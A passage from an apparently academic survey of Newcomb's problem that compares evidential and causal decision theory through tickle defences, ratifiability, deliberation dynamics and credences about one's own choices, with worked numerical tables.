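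An initial inclination could play the same part. Ahmed suggested that participants in Shafir and Tversky's experiment may have thought the program identified the causes of their first inclinations. If so, taking both boxes would have been the right choice under EDT, because participants could notice those inclinations for themselves. Neal accepts the inference but sees little reason to think that participants believed this about the program.

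Neal also doubts that the tickle explains why people think Susan should smoke. He suspects that they reason causally and that followers of EDT thought of the tickle afterwards. Ahmed thinks that someone who can sense the tickle is not in a real smoking lesion case, meaning one that could help decide between EDT and CDT. On this view, the defence makes the two theories agree about the example, so the example no longer counts against EDT.

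### Eells's argument from self-knowledge

A predictor might rely on something that produces no noticeable feeling. In work published in 1981 and 1982, Eells argued that a rational chooser has a suitable tickle anyway, which is knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this a metatickle. As Huttegger presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some fact about the chooser, the common cause, influences both the forecast and her choice.
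2. If she is rational, it influences her choice only by giving her beliefs and desires that make that choice the best one.
3. She believes that this is how it works.
4. Through deliberation, she comes to know what her beliefs and desires are.

A rational person with the same beliefs and desires would make the same choice whether or not the common cause was present. So once the chooser knows her beliefs and desires, she learns nothing more from her choice about the common cause, and therefore nothing more about the forecast. If her credence that the closed box is full is then f, it remains f whether she supposes that she one-boxes or that she two-boxes. Her estimate of the predictor's accuracy in her own case is therefore f if she one-boxes and 1 − f if she two-boxes, and EDT, like CDT, favours two-boxing by $1,000. She can accept that the predictor is right about 90 per cent of other one-boxers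 and 90 per cent of other two-boxers while denying that these figures apply to her.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists among the key ideas of Eells's defence that a rational agent's choices depend only on beliefs, desires and rational deliberation, and that the agent knows this. Eells had also assumed that the common cause forms a "conjunctive fork" with its effects, meaning that the effects are independent of each other once one knows whether the cause is present. Eells and Sober drop this assumption in *Common Causes and Decision Theory* and base the defence on the nature of rational deliberation instead.

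### Jeffrey on ratifiability

In 1981 Jeffrey gave a different argument for a similar view. He argued that people act on the credences and desires they have at the end of deliberation, which may differ from the ones they started with. One-boxing may be evidence of a full box when a chooser begins to think, but by the end she already knows what she has decided, so she learns nothing new from carrying it out.

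He also proposed a test called ratifiability. An option passes if, supposing that one has finally decided on it, no other option would have a higher expected payoff. The test separates deciding from acting, since a chooser who has decided on one box could still reach for both. Suppose that the closed box is full with probability 0.9 for people who decide on one box and 0.1 for people who decide on both, whatever they then do:

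| | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on one box | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Decided on both boxes | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Taking both boxes is better in each row, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* treats ratifiability as a conservative revision of EDT, unlike defences that leave the theory unchanged.

The result depends on the act giving no further evidence about the prediction once the decision is known. If the predictor could also foresee last-second slips, someone who had decided on one box but reached for both would probably find the closed box empty. In that case, only one-boxing would pass the test.

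Jeffrey later came to see ratifiability as problematic and turned to whether conditional probabilities are "rigid", meaning that they stay constant while a chooser grows more or less confident of each act. Suppose the probability of a full box stays at 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. A chooser undecided between the acts has a credence of 0.5 that the box is full. If she becomes 99 per cent sure that she will take one box, this credence rises to 0.892, though she has learned only which act she is likely to choose.

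She may find that hard to accept and keep her credence in a full box at 0.5. But then, when she is 99 per cent sure of one-boxing, the probability of a full box given one-boxing must lie between 0.495 and 0.505, so it can't still be 0.9. She must give up either her fixed credence in a full box or the fixed conditional probabilities that supported one-boxing. Jeffrey eventually argued that Newcomb problems are not decisions, because people who face them have too much evidence about how their acts correlate with the world to see themselves as choosing freely.

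### When the common cause affects how people reason

The main objection to Eells is that a common cause might influence which decision rule people follow, or how well they reason, without changing what they believe or want. Introspection might not reveal this influence before they choose. Neal points out that Newcomb's problem seems to require such a cause. Everyone in it wants more money and believes the same description of the boxes, so any difference in their choices must come from their decision rules or how well they apply them.

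Suppose that 1,000 people have the same relevant beliefs and desires and the same initial inclination. Half have a trait that leads 80 per cent of them to one-box after deliberating, while only 20 per cent of the other half one-box. The predictor can detect the trait and forecasts each person's likelier choice, so it is right about 80 per cent of one-boxers and 80 per cent of two-boxers. A chooser who examines her beliefs, desires and inclination learns only what she shares with the others, so her estimate of the predictor's accuracy in her own case should still be 0.8 for both acts.

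Eells and Ahmed both considered and dismissed the idea that a common cause, such as the smoking lesion, affects people's choices through their decision rule. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also lead people to smoke if they had never heard of its link with cancer. EDT and CDT agree about what those people should do, so the lesion can't be making them smoke by getting them to follow one theory instead of the other. Eells argued that the common cause makes no difference to which act a rational agent with given beliefs and desires judges best, so it can't affect her decision rule.

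Neal thinks Ahmed is right about the lesion Ahmed has in mind, but Neal describes a different one. In his story, everyone once believed, wrongly, that smoking and cancer were correlated without either causing the other. Everyone wanted to smoke but wanted much more to avoid cancer, and some people smoked while others abstained. Researchers later found that a real correlation had appeared, and a randomized trial showed that smoking did not cause the cancer. When researchers interviewed smokers and non-smokers, they found no difference in their beliefs and desires. Neal thinks the only explanation left is that something like a lesion both causes cancer and makes people more likely to use a rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking.

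He replies to Eells that the argument requires everyone involved to be perfectly rational, which includes having worked out the correct decision theory. In the debate over Newcomb's problem, careful people have stuck to different rules for decades, so many of them must be mistaken, whichever side is right. If everyone were perfectly rational, they would all choose the same way, and predicting their choices would be trivial.

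Neal also observes that Ahmed himself accepts a very similar possibility in the prisoner's dilemma. Ahmed imagines two players who believe they share an unpredictable process of deliberation. A player can't predict her decision from her beliefs, desires and passing inclinations. She finds out only by deciding, so her decision is still evidence about what the other player will do.

These replies seem to refute the claim that self-knowledge always screens off the choice, but they don't show that EDT gives the right advice in the cases that remain. In Neal's story, Susan feels no telltale desire before she decides, so smoking would be bad news, and EDT seems to tell her to abstain. Neal thinks she should smoke anyway. He compares her to someone who notices that people he considers rational get cancer more often than others, and asks whether such a person could expect to avoid cancer by doing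 something he considers irrational.

### Huttegger's model of deliberation

Eells and Jeffrey assumed that by the end of deliberation the chooser would know enough about herself to break the link between act and forecast, but Huttegger thinks they paid too little attention to how she would get there. He treats deliberation as a process over time, building on a model by Brian Skyrms. The model follows the chooser's credence that she will take both boxes, along with the probability that the closed box is full given each act. (Some philosophers deny that a deliberating chooser can have credences about her own acts, but Huttegger assumes that she can.)

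The gap is the difference between the two conditional probabilities. It equals the sum of the own-case accuracies minus 1, so EDT favours one-boxing when the gap is above 0.001. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the gap is 0.8. Skyrms assumed that as the chooser thinks, she becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently has the higher expected payoff under EDT. If the gap stays at 0.8, she becomes steadily more confident that she will one-box.

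Skyrms represented Eells's idea by letting the gap shrink to zero as the chooser approaches certainty about either act. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is 3.2 × x × (1 − x), where x is her credence that she will take both boxes. When she is evenly divided, the gap is 0.8, so she moves towards one-boxing and the gap narrows. When she is about 99.97 per cent sure of one-boxing, the gap reaches 0.001 and the two acts are worth the same. If she became any surer, two-boxing would look better and she would move back, so she stays at that point, in Skyrms's words "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only a chooser who began more than 99.97 per cent sure of two-boxing would end up certain of it.

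This was a problem for Eells because it leaves both acts permissible, whereas CDT forbids one-boxing. Eells responded by adding the chooser's sense of urgency about reaching a decision. Huttegger objects that this creates a new decision theory, since urgency is not among the preferences EDT uses. He also doubts that urgency alone would lead to two-boxing.

His own solution is to let the gap close as deliberation goes on, however confident the chooser is about what she will do. Once it has closed, it stays closed. He specifies only the directions of change and leaves the speeds open, but we can see the effect by supposing that each round of reflection halves the gap:

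| Rounds of reflection | Gap | Advantage of one-boxing under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | $799,000 |
| 3 | 0.1 | $99,000 |
| 6 | 0.0125 | $11,500 |
| 9 | 0.0016 | $563 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | −$219 |

For the first nine rounds, the chooser grows more confident that she will one-box. From the tenth round on, two-boxing is worth more, and her confidence in one-boxing starts to fall. If she thinks long enough, she becomes certain that she will take both boxes. In Skyrms's model, deliberation stops when the two acts are worth the same. Here she keeps examining her attitudes past that point, because her act and the prediction are still correlated and she may have more to learn.

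The model leaves open how likely the forecast is to be right. In Huttegger's simplest version, the chooser ends with a credence of 0.5 that the closed box is full, whether she supposes that she one-boxes or two-boxes, so both own-case accuracies are 0.5. In another version, she ends up certain that the box is empty whatever she does, so her own-case accuracy is 1 for two-boxing and 0 for one-boxing. The two accuracies add up to 1 in both versions, which is enough for EDT to recommend two-boxing.

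Huttegger shows that EDT leads to two-boxing if reflection closes the gap, or at least brings it below 0.001. He argues that reflection should do this when the chooser acts with what he calls integrity, meaning that her choice depends only on her credences, her desires and a decision rule she considers correct. It may not if she believes the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions, a belief he considers uncomfortable but not irrational.

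A predictor's good record gives people some reason to believe that reflection won't uncover everything the predictor used. Suppose it had correctly predicted 90 per cent of one-boxers and 90 per cent of two-boxers among people who had reflected for as long as they wished. Their reflection evidently did not uncover everything the predictor was using, and a chooser would need some reason to expect hers to uncover more.

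Lewis raised a related objection to the tickle defence. He accepted that a fully rational agent could not face a Newcomb problem if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Such people may choose on some basis other than their beliefs and desires, or may be unable to tell how strong their beliefs and desires are. Huttegger replies that we should compare the best versions of EDT and CDT, and that whether people can follow them is a separate question. That may be fair when comparing theories, but a real chooser who wants to estimate the predictor's accuracy has to allow for the limits of her self-knowledge.

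### Bermúdez's challenge

José Luis Bermúdez examined real situations that philosophers had offered as Newcomb problems and concluded in 2018 that none of them qualified. He challenged anyone who thinks that Newcomb's problem should change how we think about EDT to describe a case completely and explain convincingly "how and why a rational decision-maker" could have the conditional probabilities it requires. Eells's argument makes this challenge hard to meet. If the chooser is rational and knows herself well, she may learn nothing about the forecast from her act, and if she lacks either quality, it is less clear what her choice shows about rational decision.

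Neal answers with his predictors that sort people into kinds. His chooser updates her beliefs correctly but doesn't know which influences on her reasoning the predictor has used, or which choice they favor. If she lives in Toronto, for example, she might share genes with other residents or have bought the same book as some of them. She can't trace all of these influences, so until she decides, her choice is still evidence about what people like her choose, and therefore about the prediction.

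This explanation is reasonable for someone who has not made up her mind, but it works less well for a philosopher who has defended two-boxing in print for thirty years. She already knows what she is going to do, so she learns very little from doing it. If the predictor has read her work, its accuracy in her case may be close to 1 for two-boxing. But if she took one box on a whim, she would probably find it empty, so its accuracy for one-boxing may be close to 0. If the two accuracies add up to no more than 1.001, she has no reason to change her mind, even under EDT.

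### Choosers who leave it to chance

Some choosers know exactly how likely they are to take one box because they have decided to use a random device. In Neal's earlier example, half of the people take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor forecasts the more likely choice for each half, so its accuracy is 0.8 for both one-boxing and two-boxing.

A chooser who knows how the predictor works and has settled on 0.8 can infer that it forecast one-boxing and that the closed box is full. If she has settled on 0.2 instead, she can infer that the box is empty.

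| Probability of one-boxing | Accuracy if they one-box | Accuracy if they two-box | Overall accuracy before the device gives a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |

Before using the device, either chooser should bet at four to one that the forecast will be right. But EDT uses the separate accuracy for each act, and these two accuracies add up to 1. For the chooser who has settled on 0.8, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, so under EDT she should ignore the device and take both boxes. In the earlier hidden-trait example, people had the same two probabilities but didn't know which was theirs, and the accuracy of 0.8 still applied to them.

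Neal suggests that if choosers may randomise, we could weaken the condition for a genuine Newcomb problem to require only that the predictor's overall accuracy stays the same. Nozick avoided the issue by stipulating that the predictor leaves the closed box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal finds this as odd as leaving it empty for anyone who uses logarithms.

A person's choice can also seem random to them without being random. In another of Neal's examples, a chooser takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. If the predictor foresaw this plan and knew the number, it could work out what she would do. Until she did the sum, her own-case accuracy would be close to 1 for both acts. Afterwards she would know the forecast, like the chooser who has settled on 0.8.

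### Paying to learn the common cause

A chooser who can't discover the common cause by introspection might be able to buy the information. In Pollock's story, the chooser is offered a $500 test for the gene that the predictor relies on. Pollock (2010), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, argues that thinking about how the predictor makes its forecasts supports a form of CDT. He would refuse the test and take both boxes. Neal agrees, but adds that the offer must be rare and must come after the forecast, because otherwise it would affect the predictor's data.

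Under CDT, paying simply wastes $500, since the chooser takes both boxes either way. Under EDT, the answer depends on what paying for the test indicates about the chooser. Suppose that the two variants are equally common and the predictor's accuracy is 0.9:

| Plan | Probability that the closed box is full | Value under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box without the test | 0.9 | $900,000 |
| Take both boxes without the test | 0.1 | $101,000 |
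| Pay, then take both, if paying is no evidence about the gene | 0.5 | $500,500 |
| Pay, then take both, if paying is as good a sign as one-boxing | 0.9 | $900,500 |

If paying for the test is no evidence about the gene, a follower of EDT should refuse the test even if it is free, because she expects to take both boxes once she knows the result. She should pay only if the probability that the closed box is full, given that she pays, is above 0.8995. That could happen if nearly everyone willing to pay had the variant that inclines people to one-box.

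Neal discusses a similar offer in his story about the lesion that affects decision rules. He thinks that under EDT Susan should pay a small sum to find out whether she has the lesion and then smoke whatever the result, which seems to him clearly irrational. This too depends on whether paying is evidence about the lesion. In the population of 1,000 described earlier, 35 per cent of people get cancer, compared with 20 per cent of non-smokers. If paying is no evidence about the lesion, Susan's credence in cancer given that she pays and smokes is 35 per cent, so under EDT she should abstain without the test if she fears cancer enough. But if people who pay are as unlikely to have the lesion as those who abstain, her credence is 20 per cent whether she pays and smokes or abstains, and under EDT she should pay as long as smoking is worth more to her than the fee.

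Pollock also calculates that if the variants are equally common, rational choosers who take both boxes will receive $501,000 on average. This assumes that their choice is no evidence about their gene. Neal objects that if rational two-boxers don't expect to find the closed box empty, they are not facing Newcomb's problem. Pollock recognises the difficulty and replies that if the predictor used a property that determined people's choices even when they deliberated rationally, those choices would not be voluntary. Neal finds this strange, because whether a choice is voluntary can't depend on whether a predictor uses the property that determines it.

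Ahmed and many other one-boxers reject Pollock's argument. Neal suspects that they resist it partly because a single gene is an unrealistic explanation, and because it is hard to imagine all the influences that might be at work and see that two-boxing is better under each of them. But a follower of EDT could agree that two-boxing pays $1,000 more under every one of them and still take one box, because until she knows which influences have shaped her, her choice is evidence about which ones they are.

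## Whether a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to its own choice

Huttegger's model tracks the chooser's credence that she will take both boxes while she is still deciding. Some philosophers think a deliberating person has no such credence, or should not have one. Without such a credence, a chooser may be unable to say how likely the forecast is to be right overall.

### What the credence affects

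Let q be the chooser's credence that she will take one box, and let R1 and R2 now stand for her own-case accuracies. Before she chooses, her credence that the forecast is right is

R1 × q + R2 × (1 − q).

Suppose that R1 is 0.7 and R2 is 0.95. Her credence that the closed box is full also depends on q:

| q | Forecast is right | Closed box is full |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.115 |
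| 0.5 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.635 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A chooser with no value for q knows only that the forecast is right with a probability between 0.70 and 0.95, and that the box is full with a probability between 0.05 and 0.70. If R1 and R2 both equal R, the forecast is right with probability R whatever the value of q, but her credence that the box is full still depends on q.

She doesn't need q to choose. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $700,000 and two-boxing $51,000 in every row, and under CDT two-boxing is always better by $1,000. She would need q to price a bet on the forecast before deciding.

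### Bets on one's own act

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 against assigning probabilities to acts that a person can perform or not as they please. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) quotes Spohn's main reason, which is that such probabilities have no role in decisions. People choose the act they like most, "be its probability as it may", so neither their choices nor their preferences reveal what the probability is.

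Spohn's second argument, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), is that nobody has a betting rate for their own current options. Someone who would as readily buy as sell a $1 bet on rain at 70 cents has a betting rate of 0.7 for rain. Betting rates are a common way to measure credence, and many philosophers identify the two.

We can apply the argument to a two-boxer who follows CDT. Suppose someone offers her a bet that costs $2,000 and pays $4,000 if she takes one box. She should buy it and take one box, because her net gain of $2,000 exceeds the $1,000 she gives up. If the bet costs $500 and pays $1,000, she should refuse it and take both boxes. The price is half the prize in each case, so a person with a betting rate for one-boxing would treat the two bets alike, but she treats them differently because she considers only the net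 gain.

Rabinowicz objects that this assumes she is certain to follow through once she has bought the bet. He considers a version that assumes only that she would probably follow through. Offering her the bet then makes one-boxing more likely, so her response can't measure how likely it was before. But a bet offered today on what she will do next week would have the same effect, so the argument would also rule out credences about future choices. Levi, who defends a view close to Spohn's, thinks people can have such credences.

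Hájek attributes the error to equating credences with betting rates. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would probably lie awake worrying. The bet would change the credence it was supposed to measure, but we wouldn't conclude that he had no credence about falling asleep.

### Levi on available options

Levi (2007) argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that credences about one's own acts would leave the principles of rational choice with nothing to rule out. Suppose a chooser prefers taking both boxes and is offered a bet that pays $100 if she takes them. She can buy the bet and take both boxes, so she should be willing to pay anything up to $100. Her betting rate for two-boxing is therefore 1. If betting rates are credences, she is certain that she will take both boxes.

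Levi also holds that an option is available to a deliberating person only if, as far as she knows, she might take it. If she is certain that she won't take one box, one-boxing is not available to her. The only available act is then the one she ought to choose, and the same would be true in every decision where one act is best. Levi concludes that she should not assign probabilities to her options. He doesn't think that having such probabilities is contradictory, but he regards them as useless in deliberation if she can't use them to calculate expected values.

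Rabinowicz replies that someone may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but if he is unsure he will change lanes, he should not accelerate. Similarly, a chooser who has any doubt that she will take both boxes should not pay $100 for a bet that can return at most $100.

Levi answers that this doubt does not arise in the situation he describes. Buying the bet and taking both boxes is a single option, and a person who has that option can carry it out. If she considers the bet by itself and wonders what she will do, she is no longer treating the act as up to her.

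Hájek questions other steps, arguing that a rational person needn't be certain she will choose rationally, since she may have evidence of her own past lapses. Even if she were certain of it, she might not yet have worked out which act is rational. That doubt is reasonable in Newcomb's problem, where experts have disagreed for decades. He also denies that being certain of one's choice removes the other options, since a diner who is certain she will order red wine can still order white.

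Levi's answer to Rabinowicz seems right about what the bet would reveal, but it weakens the link between betting and credence. If a chooser pays $100 for the bet because she can make sure of winning, the price reflects her control over the act, not how strongly she expected to perform it. Levi himself says that such a betting rate does not reveal a degree of belief. That leaves the claim that credences about one's own acts are useless. They are useless for choosing between the boxes, but they are useful for estimating how likely the forecast is to be right overall.

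### Why a chooser might know more than an onlooker

Hájek's most persuasive argument is that the chooser usually has better evidence about her act than anyone else. An onlooker who has read her essays on decision theory may be 90 per cent confident that she will take both boxes. The chooser knows what she wrote, and she can also notice a slight inclination that nobody else can see. It would be odd if the onlooker could have a credence about her act and she could not.

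He adds that on Levi's view her credence would vanish when she began to deliberate and reappear when she finished, although neither change would be a response to evidence. She would also have to give up credences about anything she thinks is correlated with her act. In the example above, a chooser who thinks the closed box is as likely to be full as empty is committed to a q of about 0.69. If she can't have a value for q, she can't have that opinion about the box either.

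James Joyce replied to Levi in 2002 by explaining how credences about one's own acts can be justified. As Hájek describes it, a person's will gives her evidence about what she will do, and this evidence overrides what others could infer from her past. Joyce treats a partly formed intention as a belief, held with some degree of confidence, that one will do the thing, and this belief is in an important sense self-justifying. If she becomes surer that she will take both boxes because she is deciding to take them, she does not also need statistics about people like her to justify her confidence.

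On this account, q changes as the chooser decides. If she begins undecided and settles on both boxes, her credence that the forecast is right rises from 0.825 to 0.95. She has learned which of the two accuracies applies, not that the predictor is more skilful than she thought. Joyce agrees with Levi that her expectations about what she will choose should not guide the choice, and considers it a fallacy to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it.

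### The deliberator's viewpoint

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a version of the view that Hájek attacks and calls DARC ("Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences"). They first reply to his complaint about vanishing credences. In their example, Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it, but she has since found new evidence and is still working out what it means. It would be misleading to report her credence as still 75 per cent, and she has not yet reached a new one. Any real person needs time to update, so such gaps are ordinary and harmless.

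Liu and Price take their deeper reason from the philosopher Richard Moran. Someone who asks herself whether she believes it will rain normally thinks about the weather, not about her own psychology. Moran calls this transparency and thinks it also holds for action. When a person is deciding, the question of what she will do becomes the question of what to do. Liu and Price imagine a guesthouse owner asking a guest whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order toast today. If the guest is still deciding, the second question in effect repeats the first.

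*Prediction and Decision* (2026) draws a similar contrast. A decision, like a prediction, gives a person a view of her own future, but she bases that view on her reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely.

Liu and Price allow the chooser a credence that she has reached by tentatively deciding, but not one that she bases on evidence about herself while she is still deliberating. Their view therefore differs little from Joyce's, and they think much of the dispute is about words such as "credence" and "deliberation". *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) argues that the thesis holds if one defines credences by behaviour, in the tradition of Frank Ramsey, but fails under a trivial extension of the same model. Vavova argues in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the view he attacks. She introduces that view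 as one about whether a deliberating person may rationally consider evidence about what she is likely to do.

A chooser might follow such a rule when choosing and still want the overall figure for another purpose. Suppose she knows that 90 per cent of people with her training take both boxes. A friend betting on the forecast can set q at 0.1 and get an overall figure of 0.925. Rabinowicz suggests a moderate reading of the thesis, on which a person can't predict her act and choose it at the same time but can switch freely between the two. On that reading, the chooser could pause her deliberation, price the bet in the same way and then return to her decision.

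### Supposing an act and learning that one has done it

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, distinguishes two ways of supposing an act. EDT treats the act as something the chooser has learned, while CDT changes only the probabilities of things that the act could affect. For example, learning that one owns a Rolex is evidence that one is rich, even though buying a Rolex makes one poorer.

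"How likely is the forecast to be right if I take one box?" therefore has two answers. If the chooser learns that she has taken one box, her credence that the predictor forecast this is R1. If she supposes it in the causal way, the forecast stays as probable as it was before, because the act cannot affect it. With R1 at 0.7 and R2 at 0.95, the answers are:

| Way of supposing the act | Forecast right if she one-boxes | Forecast right if she two-boxes | Sum |
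|---|---|---|---|
| As something she learns | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.65 |
| Causally, with q = 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Causally, with q = 0.1 | 0.115 | 0.885 | 1 |

Only the first row describes the predictor's accuracy in the sense that EDT requires. Fusco uses this sense when she describes a reliable predictor as one whose accuracy given each act stays the same, no matter how confident the chooser becomes that they will choose one act or the other.

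The causal answers depend on q, so a causal theorist who accepts Levi's view may be unable to give them. Hájek notes that CDT seems to need credences about acts whenever the chooser thinks her act is correlated with facts she can't influence. CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem doesn't depend on q, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever q is. But its advice can depend on q in problems where an act becomes less attractive as it becomes more likely.

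### Conditional probabilities without a credence about the act

One compromise is that the chooser has no credence about which act she will choose but does have probabilities conditional on each act. The usual definition of conditional probability as a ratio seems to rule this out, because it leaves R1 undefined unless she assigns a probability to taking one box.

The alternative is to treat conditional probabilities as basic, so that she can have them without having the probabilities in the ratio. Hájek, who has long argued for this, points out that the probability of any statement given that same statement should be 1, even if the statement has no probability of its own. Rabinowicz requires only that one could fill in the missing probabilities consistently. R1 = 0.7 and R2 = 0.95 meet this requirement because they are consistent with any value of q between 0 and 1. Levi can accept the result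 too, since he approves of theories that evaluate an option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option.

The chooser thus keeps both own-case accuracies and everything EDT derives from them. She can even bet on them without running into Spohn's difficulty, provided the bet is conditional on her act. Suppose a bet pays $100 if the forecast is right, but is called off and her money returned if she takes both boxes. At the fair price of $70, her expected gain is zero whichever act she chooses, so the bet gives her no reason to favour either. Without the refund, the difficulty returns, because the bet's expected payoff depends on her act whenever R1 and R2 differ. At q = 0.5 the fair price is $82.50, and she would lose $12.50 on average by one-boxing and gain $12.50 on average by two-boxing.

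The compromise works only if the chooser starts with accuracy by act. Levi describes the predictor by the probability of each choice given that the predictor forecast it. If this is 0.9 for both forecasts, R1 is 0.9 when the two forecasts are equally likely, but only 0.5 when a one-box forecast has probability 0.1. To find R1, the chooser needs a probability for each forecast, and those probabilities also determine q, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.18 in the second. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. His conclusion doesn't follow if somebody tells the chooser R1 and R2 directly.

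But Rabinowicz shows that a chooser who applies both kinds of accuracy to herself has a credence about her act, even if she doesn't want one. In the earlier record of 1,000 people, R1 and R2 were both 0.9, and half of the one-box forecasts were correct. If she applies all three figures to herself, her credence q that she will one-box must be 0.1.

The chooser also gives up the overall accuracy figure, except when R1 and R2 are equal, and much of what she could learn from her own leanings. Suppose that 80 per cent of people who feel an early pull towards taking one box go on to do so, and that R1 and R2 are still 0.7 and 0.95 among them. If she feels the pull and sets q at 0.8, she gets a probability of 0.75 that the forecast is right and 0.57 that the closed box is full. Under the compromise, she must ignore both the 80 per cent figure and a survey showing that 57 per cent of such people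 found the box full, because the survey result, together with R1 and R2, implies the same q.

She may still revise R1 and R2 if the predictor has been more or less accurate with people who felt that pull. If the pull screens off her act from the forecast, she can infer what the closed box probably contains from the pull alone, without assigning a probability to her own choice.

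## When the accuracy depends on what the chooser believes

So far this report has treated the chooser's beliefs as evidence about whether the forecast is right, but they can also affect whether it is right. People who hear that a predictor is 90 per cent accurate may choose differently from people who hear that it is 60 per cent accurate, and they may be easier or harder to predict. Someone who learns the forecast itself may decide to defy it.

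### Announcing an accuracy

This dependence complicates the scheme in which Neal's predictor gathers its first data by having false witnesses vouch for its accuracy. If the data show that the predictor can't achieve the figure people heard, it has to tell a new sample a lower one, which may change how those people choose. The search ends at a self-consistent accuracy, which is one the predictor achieves when people are told to expect it.

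Suppose that the best it can achieve is 0.6 + 0.2 × the announced accuracy. An announced accuracy a is then self-consistent if a = 0.6 + 0.2 × a, which gives a = 0.75. A predictor that didn't know the formula could still find this value by announcing, in each round, what it had achieved in the round before:

| Round | Announced | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.756 |
| 3 | 0.756 | 0.7512 |
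| 4 | 0.7512 | 0.7502 |

Each round removes four-fifths of the remaining error. A predictor that began by announcing 0.5 would approach 0.75 from below.

The search could also fail. Neal imagines that people told that the accuracy is 0.7 behave in ways that limit the predictor to 0.65, that people told 0.65 limit it to 0.6, and so on, until only 0.5 is self-consistent. A predictor can always achieve 0.5 by tossing a coin, but at that accuracy EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. Neal thinks this outcome is unlikely. He expects people to two-box more often when they think the predictor is less accurate, but sees little reason for them to become less predictable too.

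Economists had met a similar problem with public forecasts, because people react to them. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, describes how Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed in 1954 that such a forecast can still come true. If the outcome stays within fixed bounds and depends continuously on the forecast, at least one forecast matches the outcome it produces. Under the same conditions, the same reasoning guarantees at least one accuracy that is correct when the chooser believes it, though the only one may be 0.5.

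Palacio-Vera points out that to find the right forecast, the forecaster has to know how people will react, including how far they will believe it. The same is true of an announced accuracy. If people in the example took the true accuracy to be midway between the announced figure and 0.5, the self-consistent value would be about 0.72 instead of 0.75. A predictor has the advantage over an economist that it can do worse on purpose. It could make any announcement between 0.5 and 0.75 true by replacing some of its forecasts with coin tosses, so 0.75 is the highest accuracy it can honestly claim in this example.

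A chooser who knew the formula and heard an announced accuracy of 0.9 would conclude that the predictor correctly predicted the choices of 78 per cent of the people who believed the announcement. But she would then no longer believe it herself, so the 78 per cent would come from people unlike her in that respect. If the announced accuracy is self-consistent, she can believe it and still be like the people for whom it is true.

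### When both boxes are transparent

The chooser may also be able to see the forecast. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the chooser opens the closed box and keeps whatever is inside before deciding whether to take the $1,000. Other writers make both boxes transparent. In either version, a full box means the predictor forecast one-boxing, and an empty one means it forecast two-boxing.

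A chooser now needs a policy for each of the two sights, which makes four policies in all:

| Policy | If the forecast is one-boxing | If the forecast is two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever is in it | Right, $1,000,000 | Wrong, $0 |
| Take both whatever is in them | Wrong, $1,001,000 | Right, $1,000 |
| Take both if the million is there, one if it isn't | Wrong, $1,001,000 | Wrong, $0 |
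| Take one if the million is there, both if it isn't | Right, $1,000,000 | Right, $1,000 |

Any predictor will be wrong about someone with the third policy and right about someone with the fourth. Neal, who credits Viger and colleagues with noticing the case of the third policy, thinks such problems are not entirely coherent, because the forecast now influences the choice. But the four kinds of people are coherent, and the predictor simply doesn't have a single accuracy that applies to all of them.

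Suppose that 1,000 people face transparent boxes. Whatever the forecast, 400 of them take one box and another 400 take both. Of the rest, 100 do what was forecast and 100 do the opposite. A predictor that knows everyone's policy is right about 900 of them. But a chooser who knows that she would defy any forecast should put the predictor's accuracy in her own case at 0, and one who knows that she would comply should put it at 1. Neither should use 0.9, even if a long record supports it, because accuracy in these cases depends on both the predictor and the chooser.

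Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, makes a similar point about predictions in general. One of his examples, from the philosopher Roger Buck, is an economist who predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe him and plant other crops, so the glut never comes. The same forecast would have come true among farmers who hadn't heard it. Harel concludes that a prediction is self-defeating only in relation to the people who react to it.

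Followers of EDT and CDT generally agree that someone looking at transparent boxes should take both, because the choice gives no further evidence about what is in them. Some people who accept neither theory would take only one. Changing what the predictor has to forecast can also make every chooser predictable again. If it only has to forecast what the chooser would do on seeing the million, it can be right about someone with the third policy. It correctly predicts that she would take both boxes if she saw the million, so it leaves the box empty, and she takes only that box and gets nothing.

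### Telling people what they will do

Philosophers argued about people with the third policy well before transparent boxes. They disagreed about whether somebody could always correctly tell a person what she was going to do, provided that her actions were determined in advance.

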